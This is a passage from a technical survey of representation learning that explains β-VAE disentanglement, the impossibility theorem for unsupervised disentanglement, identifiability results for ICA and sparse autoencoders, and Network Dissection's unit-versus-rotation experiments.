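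If size has its own dimension, the difference there is close to zero whenever size is fixed, and the classifier's job is easy.

| Representation of dSprites | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| True values of the factors | 100 |
| DC-IGN, a method trained with some labels | 99.3 |
| β-VAE with β = 4 | 99.2 |
| Principal component analysis | 84.9 |
| InfoGAN, a rival method without labels | 73.5 |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6 |
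| Raw pixels | 45.8 |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1 |

The high score of principal component analysis suggests that the test is lenient, since Higgins and colleagues say that such methods don't generally find the true factors. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, found a more serious flaw. One of their β-VAEs scored 100% although it encoded only the two positions and size and ignored rotation. When one of the three encoded factors was fixed, its dimension showed a difference near zero. When none of the three dimensions showed this, the classifier could identify rotation as the fixed factor. Higgins and colleagues' own result doesn't depend on this flaw, because the traversals of their model clearly show rotation. The test can also give a high score when a factor is spread over several dimensions, because its classifier is linear.

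### Why the prior cannot choose the axes

It isn't obvious why β-VAE should line up factors with single dimensions. Its prior is a standard Gaussian, whose density depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating it changes nothing. Suppose one dimension of a code for faces holds the viewing angle a and another holds skin brightness s. We can replace them with 0.71(a + s) and 0.71(a − s), and have the decoder undo this rotation first. The reconstructions are the same and the codes are as close to the prior as before, but now both dimensions change when the face turns.

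Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) proved in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that rotating a VAE's code, with the decoder undoing the rotation, does not change the value of the ideal VAE objective, in which the encoder's noise can have any shape. Multiplying the KL penalty by β does not remove this symmetry, because rotation leaves the penalty unchanged. (A later impossibility theorem extends the problem well beyond rotations.) On this argument alone, a VAE's code has no more of a privileged basis than word vectors do, so any alignment between its dimensions and the factors must have another cause.

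### Limited capacity

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) treated each dimension of the code as a noisy channel. The KL term is an upper limit on how much information the channels can carry about an input. When β is high, the codes for different images overlap, and the decoder often confuses them. This adds the least reconstruction error when images with similar codes also look similar, so training favours a smooth code. In a test with blurry dots at different positions, an ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four dimensions, with sudden jumps in places, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two dimensions without jumps.

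Burgess and colleagues point out that smoothness alone would still allow the axes to rotate. Their second idea was that factors differ in how much they help with reconstruction. To test this, they gave a simplified model the true factors of dSprites, each with its own adjustable noise, and slowly raised the total capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats the model encoded only the two position factors, which shared the capacity equally. Position matters most for reconstruction because an error of a few pixels ruins the whole image. The model began encoding size at about 6 nats, followed by shape and finally rotation.

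This suggested a way to avoid blurry images. Instead of multiplying the KL term by β, Burgess and colleagues penalised its distance from a target C:

E[log p(x|z)] − γ · |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

They used γ = 1,000 and raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. On a coloured version of dSprites, the network learned separate dimensions for position, size, shape and rotation, plus three for colour, and its reconstructions looked nearly identical to the originals. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) calls this variant AnnealedVAE.

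### Independent noise in each dimension

Factors of different value need channels of different precision. Burgess and colleagues suspected that this aligns the code because the encoder in practice adds independent noise to each dimension, so it can vary the precision only from one dimension to another, and not along diagonal directions. Rolínek and colleagues turned this into a proof, which they illustrated with a small linear decoder. It turns a code (x, y) into three outputs:

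4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y

Noise in x and y causes an average squared error of

(4² + 3² + 5²)σₓ² + (1² + 1² + 1²)σᵧ² = 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ²

The KL term penalizes precision through −log σₓ² − log σᵧ², which depends only on the product σₓσᵧ. If this product has a fixed value s, the error is at least 2√(50·3)·s, or about 24.5s. The network reaches this minimum by making x much more precise than y.

If the code is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, then without noise the outputs don't change. With noise, the error becomes 30.5σₓ² + 22.5σᵧ², which is at least 52.4s for the same overall precision. Both dimensions now strongly affect the outputs, so the network can't save precision on either.

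The two numbers under the square root are the squared lengths of the decoder's columns, each of which shows how one code dimension changes the outputs. Rotating the code changes the lengths of the columns but not the area of the parallelogram between them. The product of the lengths is therefore smallest when the columns are at right angles, which in this example gives about 23.2s. For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues proved the same result about the small changes around each code, provided that each dimension is either precise or switched off. This condition held for more than 90% of the training time in all their experiments. The optimum resembles principal component analysis applied locally. Rolínek and colleagues called the effect accidental because they assumed that researchers had chosen independent noise for convenience.

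They tested the explanation by allowing the encoder's noise to be correlated across dimensions, which restores the rotational symmetry. On dSprites, their disentanglement score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder without noise. With correlated noise, the decoder's columns were almost as far from perpendicular as those of a random decoder. On artificial data generated by a linear rule, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.71. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) reports a similar experiment on dSprites, averaged over five runs, in which disentanglement broadly increased with β only if the noise was independent across dimensions.

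The experiments are strong evidence that independent noise causes the alignment. But the network aligns its dimensions with perpendicular changes in the pixels, which match the true factors only if the factors change the image in roughly perpendicular ways. The linear version of the argument also needs the factors to differ in strength, because if two perpendicular factors are equally strong, every rotation of them gives the same loss. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites come close to this case. Higgins and colleagues found that the two position dimensions usually matched the horizontal and vertical axes anyway, but noted that this was not guaranteed. The low score of 0.33 also depends heavily on the metric, since β-VAEs with the same β = 4 had scored 99% on Higgins's test.

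### Penalising only the dependence between dimensions

Another line of work asked which part of the KL term is useful. Averaged over the dataset, it splits into two parts, which Kim and Mnih write as

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here I(x; z) is the information that the code carries about the input, and q(z) is the distribution of codes over all inputs together. Raising β penalises both parts. Penalising the second pushes the dimensions towards independence, but penalising the first throws away information that the decoder needs, which is why the images become blurry. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the second part further:

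KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The first term on the right is the total correlation. It measures how far the distribution of codes is from the one we would get if each dimension kept its own distribution but varied independently of the others. If two dimensions always held the result of the same fair coin toss, for example, their total correlation would be log 2, or about 0.69. The other term measures only how far each dimension's distribution is from the prior.

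Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by β. The two objectives are the same if β = 1 + γ, but the methods estimate the total correlation differently. Computing it exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset at every step. FactorVAE takes a batch of codes and shuffles each dimension separately, which destroys any dependence between dimensions. A second network learns to tell shuffled codes from real ones, and its output gives an estimate of the total correlation. β-TCVAE instead applies a weighted formula to each batch, which needs no second network but gives a biased estimate.

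On dSprites, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's own metric, compared with 0.73 for β-VAE at the same reconstruction error of about 45. On a set of 3D scenes, the two methods had similar top scores, with reconstruction errors of 3,515 for FactorVAE and 3,570 for β-VAE. Chen and colleagues also found a better trade-off between reconstruction and disentanglement than with β-VAE. Removing the penalty on information made no significant difference in their tests, so most of the benefit seems to come from penalizing total correlation.

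Low total correlation isn't enough for disentanglement, however. Kim and Mnih point out that a code that ignores the input has zero total correlation, so comparing models on this measure only makes sense at a similar reconstruction error. A code that follows the Gaussian prior exactly also has zero total correlation, however it is rotated, so any alignment between its dimensions and the factors has to come from something else, such as the encoder's noise. Neither FactorVAE nor β-VAE reliably captured shape in dSprites, which Kim and Mnih attributed partly to the use of continuous dimensions for a factor with only three values.

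### Few dense factors and many rare features

These methods treat a feature as a factor of variation and look for it in a single dimension of the code. Higgins and colleagues assume that the code has at least as many dimensions as there are factors. Their codes had ten dimensions for dSprites and 32 for chairs and faces. Every sprite image has a position, a size and a rotation, so the factors are dense, meaning that they are never absent.

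Superposition concerns the opposite case of many sparse features. Higgins and colleagues considered a code whose capacity is lower than the number of factors. They wrote that such a code "necessarily has to be entangled" and treated this as a sign that β was too high. This is reasonable for dense factors, because they would interfere in every image. Rare features can share dimensions with little interference, as in Hinton's word-set calculation. The KL penalty also works against sharing, because it switches off dimensions that don't improve reconstruction enough to offset their penalty. The β-VAE for dSprites used only about half of its ten dimensions.

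Elhage and colleagues describe disentanglement as imposing a strong privileged basis on codes that have none by default. Neurons usually have one already, so in their view the main obstacle to reading neurons is superposition. They also suggest that superposition may be "a major reason why disentanglement is difficult". Disentanglement methods often assume a few important variables, such as an object's orientation, but realistic data may also contain many rare features that matter little individually but a lot together. A β-VAE would tend to lose these rare features because it drops whatever contributes least to average reconstruction.

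They also argue that the Gaussian prior may force a network to mix rare features. A rare feature is far from Gaussian because it is zero for most inputs. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many such features is closer to Gaussian, so mixing them helps the network match the prior.

Elhage and colleagues had not studied generative models and offered this as a conjecture. It can't be the whole explanation, because disentanglement is unreliable even on dSprites, where a ten-dimensional code can represent all five factors without superposition. The freedom to rotate the code is enough to explain that unreliability. The conjecture is more plausible for photographs of faces or everyday scenes, but the usual disentanglement scores would not settle it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that they measure statistical independence, not the compression of many features into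 few dimensions.

### Later work

Researchers have continued to modify the same design. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) replaces each continuous dimension with a choice from a fixed list of values and keeps the penalty on total correlation. Kim and Mnih had proposed something similar for factors such as shape. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) combines a β-VAE with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It does this partly because the best β is still practically impossible to find, and partly because Burgess and colleagues' hand-made schedule for increasing capacity is hard to control on new datasets. The diffusion model is meant to increase the capacity automatically.

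Other researchers have turned the accident that Rolínek described into an explicit assumption about the data, that the factors have perpendicular effects, and identifiability depends on this assumption. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) starts with normalizing flows, which are invertible networks with no built-in preference for perpendicular effects, and finds that adding this preference improves disentanglement. It also tests removing the preference from a β-VAE, by replacing the model's independent noise with a more flexible distribution and leaving the rest of the model and its training unchanged.

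## The proof that unsupervised disentanglement needs assumptions

A β-VAE's objective has the same value for a code and a rotated copy of it, unless something else, such as independent noise, distinguishes them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this ambiguity extends far beyond Gaussian codes and rotations. For any set of independent factors, there are infinitely many other sets of independent variables that explain the data equally well and in which every variable mixes all the factors. An unsupervised method has only the data to learn from, so it cannot identify the right set.

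### The theorem

Let z = (z₁, ..., z_d) be two or more independent factors with a joint density p(z) = p(z₁)·...·p(z_d). Theorem 1 states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, each mapping the possible values of z onto themselves, such that

- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere, and
- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u.

The condition on the derivatives means that every new variable depends on every old factor, which Locatello and his coauthors call complete entanglement. The condition on the probabilities means that the new variables have the same distribution as the old factors, so the new variables are also independent of each other.

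The simplest case is a pair of independent standard Gaussian factors, rotated by 45 degrees:

y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (E[z₂²] − E[z₁²])/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The pair (y₁, y₂) therefore has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂), although any change in z₁ changes both y₁ and y₂.

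Rotation alone does not work for uniform variables. If z₁ and z₂ are uniform between 0 and 1, their values fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. Near a corner of the diamond, a high y₁ forces y₂ into a narrow range, so the new variables are not independent. The proof avoids this by going through Gaussian variables:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever distribution the factor had.
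2. Replace each percentile by the value that a standard Gaussian has at that percentile.
3. Rotate the Gaussian values.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, so that each variable has its original distribution again.

For example, the uniform values (0.9, 0.5) become the Gaussian values (1.28, 0). A 45-degree rotation turns these into (0.91, −0.91), which correspond to the percentiles (0.82, 0.18). If the first factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the second stays the same, both new variables change, giving (0.5, 0.5). Any angle except a multiple of 90 degrees works, so there are infinitely many such functions. With more than two factors, the proof replaces the 45-degree rotation with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries.

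### What the theorem rules out

Suppose a process g generates each image x from its factors z, so x = g(z). The mixed variables f(z) generate the same images through a different process, which undoes f and then applies g. If a method recovers z perfectly, its code is completely entangled with respect to f(z). So no unsupervised method can guarantee a disentangled code for every possible generating process. More data would not help, because both processes produce the same distribution of images.

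The theorem still allows a method to succeed on particular data if the method favours some codes over others and the true factors are of the kind it favours. Locatello and colleagues call such preferences inductive biases and point out that a method needs one that fits the data. In β-VAE, for example, the bias comes from the independent noise and fits only data whose factors have roughly perpendicular effects on the pixels.

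The theorem covers only independent factors, though the paper suggests that something similar should hold for dependent ones. It describes the theorem as "perhaps unsurprisingly" true, since statisticians had known related results for decades. The paper's contribution was an explicit construction in which every new variable mixes all the factors.

### Other ways to score disentanglement

To find out how well the biases of existing methods work in practice, Locatello and his coauthors compared six methods on six metrics. One metric was Higgins's classifier score. The others were:

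| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| FactorVAE score | How often the code dimension that varies least reveals which factor is fixed |
| Mutual information gap (MIG) | For each factor, how much more information the best dimension carries about it than the second-best |
| SAP score | For each factor, how much better the best single dimension predicts it than the second-best |
| DCI Disentanglement | Whether each dimension is useful for predicting only one factor |
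| Modularity | Whether each dimension shares information with only one factor |

Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to correct a flaw they had found in Higgins's metric. The score fixes one factor in a batch of 64 images and divides the variance of each dimension within the batch by its variance over the whole dataset. The dimension with the smallest ratio counts as a vote for the fixed factor, and a majority rule learns which dimension goes with which factor. If the code does not encode rotation, no dimension stays constant when rotation is fixed, so the vote goes to a dimension that belongs to another factor and the score falls.

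MIG divides the gap for each factor by the factor's entropy. Horizontal position in dSprites has 32 equally likely values, so its entropy is log 32, or about 3.47 nats. If one dimension carries 2.8 nats about it and the next best carries 0.7, the gap is (2.8 − 0.7)/3.47, or about 0.61. When the top two dimensions carry equal information about a factor, the gap is zero. MIG therefore penalises a code with two dimensions for rotation, such as the one Higgins and colleagues found, while Modularity does not penalise it if neither dimension encodes anything else.

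All the metrics except Modularity ranked models similarly on dSprites and two of its variants, but they agreed only mildly on the other datasets. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, added a seventh metric and traced systematic differences between the metrics to their definitions of disentanglement and to how they estimate the relation between factors and dimensions. A high score on one metric is therefore weak evidence of a high score on another.

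### The study of 12,000 models

The six methods were β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE, which penalises correlations between code dimensions directly. The seven datasets were dSprites, three variants of it (with coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds, or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shape), and three sets of images of 3D objects. Locatello and his coauthors trained each method on each dataset with six regularisation strengths, such as different values of β, and 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same network architecture and a ten-dimensional code.

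They then tried to predict the disentanglement scores from the settings. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance on average, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed. A good run with a badly chosen regularisation strength often beat a bad run with a well-chosen one, and no method was consistently better than the others.

Training many models and keeping the best would get around this if one could recognise the best without labels. The researchers tried to do so from the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full objective and the total correlation, but no clear pattern emerged. They also tried to transfer settings. They picked the method and strength that scored highest for one seed, metric and dataset, and compared a new run using these settings with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the transferred settings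 did at least as well:

| Metric | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A strategy that did not help would score about 50%. Labels on one dataset are therefore of little use for choosing a model on another, which is the realistic task.

The experiment shows that the biases of these methods are too weak to produce the same code reliably. It doesn't test the theorem, which would be true even if all 50 seeds had produced the same code. The researchers fixed the six strengths in advance to avoid favouring any method, so some methods might have done better with different strengths.

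Locatello and his coauthors also tested whether disentangled codes reduce the amount of data needed for later tasks, which was one of the main arguments for them. The task was to predict the true factors from the code. For each model, they divided the accuracy after training on 100 labelled examples by the accuracy after 10,000, so a high ratio means that few examples are enough. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study had few reliably disentangled codes to test. They warn that the result might change with other models.

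### Independent component analysis

The same problem arose much earlier in independent component analysis (ICA), which aims to recover independent sources, such as several people's voices, from recordings that mix them. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different data distributions. In practice they allow harmless ambiguities, such as the order and scale of the sources.

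If the mixing is linear, ICA works as long as the sources are not Gaussian. With two sources, one can first rescale the recordings so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which leaves only an unknown rotation. Suppose someone proposes a solution (y₁, y₂) that is the true pair (s₁, s₂) rotated by an angle θ, and let g₁ and g₂ be the logarithms of the true sources' densities. The log density of the proposed solution is then

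log p(y₁, y₂) = g₁(y₁ cos θ − y₂ sin θ) + g₂(y₁ sin θ + y₂ cos θ)

If y₁ and y₂ are independent, this must be a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂. Differentiating it once by each variable must therefore give zero:

sin θ · cos θ · [g₂″(s₂) − g₁″(s₁)] = 0

If θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, the proposed solution is the true one apart from order and sign. Otherwise g₂″(s₂) must equal g₁″(s₁) for all values of s₁ and s₂. Since these vary independently, both second derivatives must be the same constant, so both log densities are quadratic and both sources are Gaussian. The sources can therefore still be recovered if only one of them is Gaussian. This is the two-source case of a proof by Hyvärinen and colleagues, who trace the general result to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

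With nonlinear mixing, independence is no longer enough to identify the sources. In 1952 Darmois gave a construction that turns any two variables into an independent pair. For example, we can replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. That percentile is uniform at every height, so it is independent of height, and height then counts as an independent component. The construction also works starting from weight or any mixture of the two. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it slightly in 1999. The result holds for any source distributions, so non-Gaussian sources do not help.

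Extra information can restore identifiability. Suppose the two Gaussian factors from the rotation example change over time, and in some known period z₁ has variance 4 while z₂ still has variance 1. The covariance of y₁ and y₂ in that period is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so the rotated pair is no longer independent, but the true factors still are. Nonlinear ICA can use such changes, or the way each source depends on its own past. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) extended the approach to other observed variables, such as a class label, if the sources are independent for each value of the variable and their distributions change enough with it. Recovery is still incomplete, because each source may be recovered only in stretched form or, in the simplest models, only as its square.

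Another option is to restrict the mixing. Buchholz et al., in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, studied functions in which the sources have perpendicular effects on the data, much like the decoders that β-VAE favours. They proved identifiability for conformal maps, a subclass that preserves angles, and found signs that the full class also excludes many false solutions. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) reaches identifiability without extra variables by assuming that the mixing is sparse.

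### Pairs of images

Disentanglement researchers also used extra information, but looked for kinds that were easier to collect than labels for every factor. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) considers, for example, pairs of pictures of different people wearing the same glasses, which are easier to collect than labels for styles of glasses. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) needed even less information. They used pairs of observations that share some factors and differ in others, such as two frames taken a moment apart in a video of a robot arm, without needing to know which factors were shared.

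Such pairs break the symmetry behind the impossibility theorem. If two images share z₂ and differ in z₁, only one coordinate of the true code changes, but both coordinates of the code rotated by 45 degrees do. A method can therefore reject the rotated code by requiring that some coordinates stay fixed. The 2020 paper proves that the factors are identifiable, up to their order and a rescaling of each axis, under these conditions:

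- the factors are independent and continuous, and the process that generates images from them is smooth and invertible;
- the number of factors that differ within a pair is known and always the same;
- for every factor, two random pairs sometimes have that factor, and no other, among the shared factors of both.

The practical method relaxes the condition on the number of factors. It encodes both images with a VAE and computes how much the two codes differ in each dimension. It treats a dimension as shared if its difference is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences, and replaces the two values with their average. Training otherwise follows β-VAE, though the ordinary setting β = 1 usually worked best.

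In a comparison of 15,000 models on five datasets, this method clearly beat all six unsupervised ones. It was competitive with them even when the researchers used labels to choose the best unsupervised models. Its training loss, which needs no labels, was good enough for choosing among its models, and this solved the selection problem of the earlier study. Models with a low loss tended to do better on later tasks, including predictions on images where a factor took values absent from training. The advantage appeared on visual puzzles only when training data were scarce.

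The researchers created the pairs artificially by drawing known factors and changing some of them, so they knew that each pair shared at least one factor. In real video, almost everything may change a little between frames, and they admit that their theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice.

### Why sparse dictionaries are a different case

The impossibility theorem doesn't directly apply to dictionary learning, although that method also searches for hidden features without labels. The theorem's alternative solutions need a process that can undo a complicated nonlinear function, whereas dictionary learning only allows weighted sums of fixed directions. The theorem also assumes that the factors have a density, and a feature that is exactly zero for most inputs has none, because it takes the value zero with positive probability.

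Sparsity also lets the method reject rotations, because rotating the code (1, 0) by 45 degrees produces two non-zero numbers instead of one. When there are as many features as dimensions, this is a form of linear ICA, since sparse features are far from Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that early work on sparse coding recognised the similarity and that later researchers seem to have forgotten it. But the simple proof above requires equal numbers of sources and recordings, so it does not apply to superposition, where there are more features than dimensions.

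Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved uniqueness for this case. Suppose that each data vector is y = Aa, where the m columns of A are the feature directions and a has at most k non-zero entries. Their condition on the dictionary is that

Aa = Aa′ implies a = a′ whenever a and a′ have at most k non-zero entries each.

This is called the spark condition. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, and the condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. The earlier directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have a spark of 3, because any two of them are independent but all three together are not. The condition therefore holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2, where (1.2, 1.6) had several codes. In general, the condition can hold only if 2k is at most the number of dimensions.

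The spark condition makes the codes unique when the dictionary is known. Hillar and Sommer proved that, with enough suitable data, it also makes the dictionary unique. Any other dictionary B that reproduces all the data with at most k active features per vector must have the same columns as A, apart from order and scale. For k = 1, the proof needs only one data vector along each column of A. B must reproduce each of these vectors with a single column, so every column of A is a multiple of some column of B. No two columns of A can be multiples of the same column of B, because the spark condition forbids parallel columns. The columns therefore match one to one.

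For larger k the data must cover the possible combinations of features. One version of the theorem needs k + 1 random vectors for every set of k features, or

(k + 1) · C(m, k)

vectors in all, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. For Arora's atoms of discourse, with m = 2,000 and k = 5, this comes to about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ word vectors, far more than there are words. The number is sufficient but may not be necessary, and Hillar and Sommer mention experiments in which much less data was enough. Their theorem also assumes a perfect reconstruction, and it gives no guarantee that a learning algorithm will find one.

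The condition is also hard to check. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, so researchers usually rely on substitutes such as low coherence, which means that no two directions are nearly parallel.

### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies Hillar and Sommer's theorem to the TopK sparse autoencoder, which keeps the k largest feature activations for each input and sets the others to zero. Suppose its encoder E recovers every code f with at most k active features from the vector Af, so that E(Af) = f. The spark condition follows, because if Af = Af′, then f = E(Af) = E(Af′) = f′. If the autoencoder also reconstructs sufficiently varied data perfectly, its dictionary is unique.

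They tested this on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions and three features active at a time. The average cosine between learned and true directions was 0.97 for TopK autoencoders and 0.63 for standard ones, which use a penalty to encourage sparsity. However, no sparse autoencoder reconstructs real activations perfectly, so training only approaches the ideal case the theorem describes.

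*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result for the case where the number of features is unknown and may exceed the number of dimensions. The proof assumes that each input contains at most a fixed number of features and that the feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) allows for imperfect reconstruction and first proves an impossibility theorem about codes instead of factors. For some dictionaries, every encoder has another that reconstructs the data within the same error limit but activates different features on some inputs. Sharing a dictionary therefore does not guarantee that two encoders activate the same features on a given input.

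They then proved that two autoencoders will have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both reconstruct the data well and meet certain further conditions. One concerns the geometry of the dictionary D. For every combination of features that occurs in the codes of two inputs taken together, the reconstruction must have nearly the same length as the code z:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where δ is small. Classical theory demands this for all possible combinations, which nobody could check for thousands of features. Nelson and colleagues need it only for combinations that the data contain. Another condition is that, for every feature, two inputs sometimes have that feature and no other in common, much like the condition on pairs of images in the 2020 theorem. If two features always occurred together, no amount of data could separate them.

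Their most elaborate design recovered almost the same active features in every run on artificial data, but on activations of the language model Pythia-160M it was slightly less consistent than an ordinary TopK autoencoder. They attribute this to training difficulties, but another possible reason is that real features do not meet the conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models because their features are correlated. It describes fine-tuning a language model around a fixed sparse autoencoder while enforcing low coherence as a promising approach. This would change the network to fit the assumption, which disentanglement researchers had tried to do from the start of training.

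Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between training runs, since nobody knows the true features of a language model. Runs that found the true features would agree, but runs can also agree on wrong directions if the data are not sparse sums of fixed directions. Shi and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder still returns a reconstruction when the features violate its assumptions, so a good reconstruction does not show whether those assumptions hold.

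## Network Dissection and the test of single units against combinations

Disentanglement researchers tried to train networks in which each unit follows one factor, with unreliable results. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues asked whether ordinary image classifiers develop such units without special training. Earlier studies had found units that seemed to detect table lamps or bicycle wheels, but much of this work relied on people judging the images that activated a unit most strongly. Bau and colleagues wanted a score that a program could compute for every unit and that would be comparable across networks.

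Network Dissection studied convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid with one activation for each position. Researchers treat each filter as one unit, so a layer with 256 units has 256 maps, and the 256 activations at any one position form a vector.

### Scoring a unit against a concept

The method needs images with concepts already labelled, so Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one called Broden, with 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts are scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

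The program scores each unit k against each concept c as follows:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask, M.
4. Compare the mask with L, the pixels that carry the label c, by computing the intersection over union (IoU):

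IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M or L or both)

Both counts are totals over the dataset, excluding images with no labels in c's category. A unit is a detector for c if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, only the highest-scoring one counts. Bau and colleagues rate a layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

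Suppose a unit's mask contains 1,000 pixels, 1,500 pixels have the label "lamp", and 300 pixels are in both. The union has 1,000 + 1,500 − 300 = 2,200 pixels, so the IoU is 300/2,200, or about 0.14, which is high enough to count the unit as a lamp detector. If 4,000 pixels have the label "ceiling" and the mask covers 150 of them, the IoU is 150/4,850, or about 0.03, which is too low to count it as a ceiling detector.

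The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a mask and a labelled region are the same size, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. Scores are low partly because the fixed 0.5% threshold keeps masks small. If a colour covers a tenth of all pixels, even a unit that responds only to that colour can score at most about 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

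"Network Dissection" also checked its labels against human judgement, using a version of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, trained to recognise types of scene. Raters saw the 15 image patches that activated a unit most strongly and decided whether a label described them. In the fifth and last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units that people had already found interpretable.

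### Rotating the layer

In 2013 Szegedy and others reported that single units in the higher layers of neural networks were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If so, meaningful concepts would lie along most directions in activation space, and a unit that detects lamps would not be evidence that the network uses individual units to separate concepts.

To test this, Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and drew a random rotation Q of the 256-dimensional space. They replaced the activation vector f(x) at every position with Qf(x) and scored the new units the same way. Each new unit is a weighted sum of all the old ones.

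The rotation loses no information, because the rest of the network can undo it and produce exactly the original output. A network can also learn from the rotated vectors directly. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, retrained the top layers of an AlexNet that classified scenes with 50.3% accuracy. Retraining raised accuracy to 51.7% with rotated inputs and 51.9% with unrotated ones.

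The number of unique detectors, however, fell by 80%. Bau and colleagues don't give exact counts, but the scale of their chart ends at about 40 detectors, so the number fell from at most about 40 to at most about eight. Smaller rotations in the same direction removed fewer detectors. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of unique detectors fell in both.

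The rotation changes only the axes, so the result is evidence that individual units are special. If most directions were interpretable, a rotated layer would have about as many detectors, though for different concepts. The result fits the later idea of a privileged basis, since convolutional networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Bau and colleagues also found far fewer detectors in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against 50.0%). They suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training, but did not test this.

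The experiment also shows why a unit's top-activating images are poor evidence of what it detects. For "head", the top images of a rotated unit looked consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the original unit's.

However, the rotation shows only that the network's units are better than random combinations. Well-chosen combinations might be better still. Most units also had no clear label. In their conference talk on *Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted 81 object detectors among the 256 units of an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene. These covered only 40 different objects because some units detected the same one. Two units, for example, detected mountains.

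### Learning the best combination

Fong and Vedaldi tested well-chosen combinations in *Net2Vec* (2018). They argued that matching single filters to concepts, mostly through the filters' strongest responses, favours cases that are easy to interpret but may not be typical of the network.

Their method learns a weight for every filter in a layer, separately for each concept. Let mₖ be 1 at positions where filter k exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The predicted mask for the concept is

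σ(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + ... + w_K·m_K)

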